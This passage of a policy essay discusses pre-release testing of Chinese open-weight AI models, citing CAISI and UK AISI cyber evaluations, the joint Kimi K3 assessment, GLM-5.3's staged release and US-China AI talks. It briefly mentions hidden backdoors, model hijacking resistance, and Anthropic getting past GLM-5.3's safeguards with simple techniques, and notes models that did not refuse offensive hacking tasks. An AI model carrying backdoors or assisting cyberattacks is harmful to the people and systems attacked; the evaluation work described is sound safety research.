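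The cost of switching to a closed model depends on the model chosen. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the prices of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both always solved. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI (2026) compared the DeepSeek model with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model of similar general ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. A start-up that chose its replacement well might pay little extra, but it could not run a closed model on its own machines.

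Testing delays could matter as much as the price of testing. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), about four months after Kimi K3. If American companies had to wait 30 days for a test result, they would lose about a quarter of the time before the next version, while foreign competitors could start at once. A government institute could shorten the wait by testing the most widely used base models first, at public expense.

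The law could also treat existing products differently depending on why a model failed. If attackers could use the weights to build a weapon, shutting down a contract-drafting service would make nobody safer, so the law could give the start-up several months to switch models. If the test found a hidden backdoor, the start-up's own customers would be in danger, so the start-up should stop using the model immediately.

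### What tests of Chinese models have found

The American centre, CAISI, found in its first DeepSeek evaluation that the company's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American models.

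Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows how it estimates such a lag. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then used a method from school testing that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Fitting this formula to all the results puts every model on one scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 12 times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's model most closely matched GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

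In DeepSeek's own results, the model had matched competitors that were only about two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public, so DeepSeek had little chance to prepare for those two. CAISI's evaluation is a good example of an outside test correcting a developer's claim. But hacking was the only dangerous ability CAISI measured, and it estimated the hacking score from a sample of the tasks. It also ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings, whereas an attacker could fine-tune it.

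UK AISI concentrated on hacking, and in July it reported results for DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 from two kinds of test. On a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

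AISI put the open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and a model that stalled in one may have struggled with long tasks in general rather than with hacking.

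Depending on the test, DeepSeek V4 Pro was therefore five months, more than seven months or eight months behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports another test in which a DeepSeek model came out ahead. The security firm A Security had seven models look for planted flaws in web applications, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The firm ran the models inside its own hacking software and included none of Anthropic's. A law that set different duties for models "six months behind" would have to specify which test to use to measure the gap.

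### The test of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together while it was still available only as a service. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The most serious result was for a model to run its own code on a target, which Kimi K3 never did and the best models did on an average of 20 flaws.

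In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate were 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A single success is weak evidence for that rate, but it shows how an average can make a model look safer than it is.

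The institutes called the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on one benchmark. They switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure those models' full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Moonshot published the weights on schedule. Neither institute had the power to stop it, and the finding that Kimi K3 trailed the leading models gave them little reason to try. In June the US administration restricted what the American centre could publish, but the restriction evidently did not cover this assessment. If the centre can publish findings about Chinese models but not American ones, buyers will get a one-sided view of the risks.

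### What a result can change after release

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. When a closed model first shows a new hacking ability, companies can repair their systems before an open-weight model catches up. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February, so defenders had about four months. CAISI finished that assessment on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights, so the result could only show that the time to prepare for this level of ability had ended.

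Companies choosing a model can also use these results. In its full report, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but might resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. The second finding would matter to a company that wants a model to read its incoming email, though an attacker running a private copy could ignore both findings.

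Developers can act on earlier experience when they prepare their next release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore withhold the weights for two weeks. Vetted security partners tested the model in the meantime. This staged release was an advance, since none of the ten developers that Casper and colleagues surveyed had reported staging one for safety reasons, but it did not produce durable safeguards. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, and that Anthropic got past its safeguards with fairly simple techniques. The delay probably did more to give defenders a head start than to strengthen the model's safeguards.

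### China's rules and the talks with Washington

A test in the developer's own country would avoid most of these problems. Before offering a model to the public in China, developers must already submit it to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it meets the country's content controls, according to Just Security. China can therefore screen models before release, but passing a check for forbidden content doesn't show whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

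*China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought China might soon change its rules as open-weight models approached the frontier. Beijing also has reasons to leave the models alone, and in November the state outlet People's Daily Online celebrated Kimi K3.1 Pro as the world's largest open-source model.

In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Both governments said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in November, saying he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian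 state outlet Sputnik.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither side announced an agreement on testing. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state outlet Global Times. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the same day Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had already said that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

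### Could the two countries accept each other's results?

The joint test of Kimi K3 by Britain and the United States shows that two governments can share the work of testing a model, but the two countries are allies, and neither had a legally required test for the other to accept. Before the United States and China could accept each other's results, both would need domestic tests worth recognising. China's required check covers content, while the American review is voluntary and excludes open-weight models. Just Security proposes a neutral international agency whose assessments all governments would accept.

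Such an agency would have trouble getting the best tests. A realistic hacking or biology test reveals what its designers know about attacks, so neither government is likely to give one to its rival. The two governments could more easily share general methods and results while each runs its own secret tests.

Open weights would make cheating on such a deal easier to detect. If China cleared a dangerous model and a developer published it, American testers could download the weights and test them, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 in about three weeks. They would discover a false result too late to recall that model, but the government responsible would have less credibility when it cleared the next one.

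Competition is a further obstacle. If American models lead Chinese ones by four to eight months, a 30-day test required only in the United States would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. If China required the same test, the lead would stay the same, but that may not reassure Washington. Qian asked people there how large a lead over China would be enough, and none had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

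Anthropic argues that testing has to be global to be effective, and considers limited cooperation on biological weapons possible because China has its own interest in preventing their use. MacCarthy also wants agreements to stay narrow and technical, and notes that the two countries already cooperate against online scam centres and child abuse networks. A first agreement could require each government to test its developers' most capable open-weight models for biological dangers before release and tell the other which ones passed.
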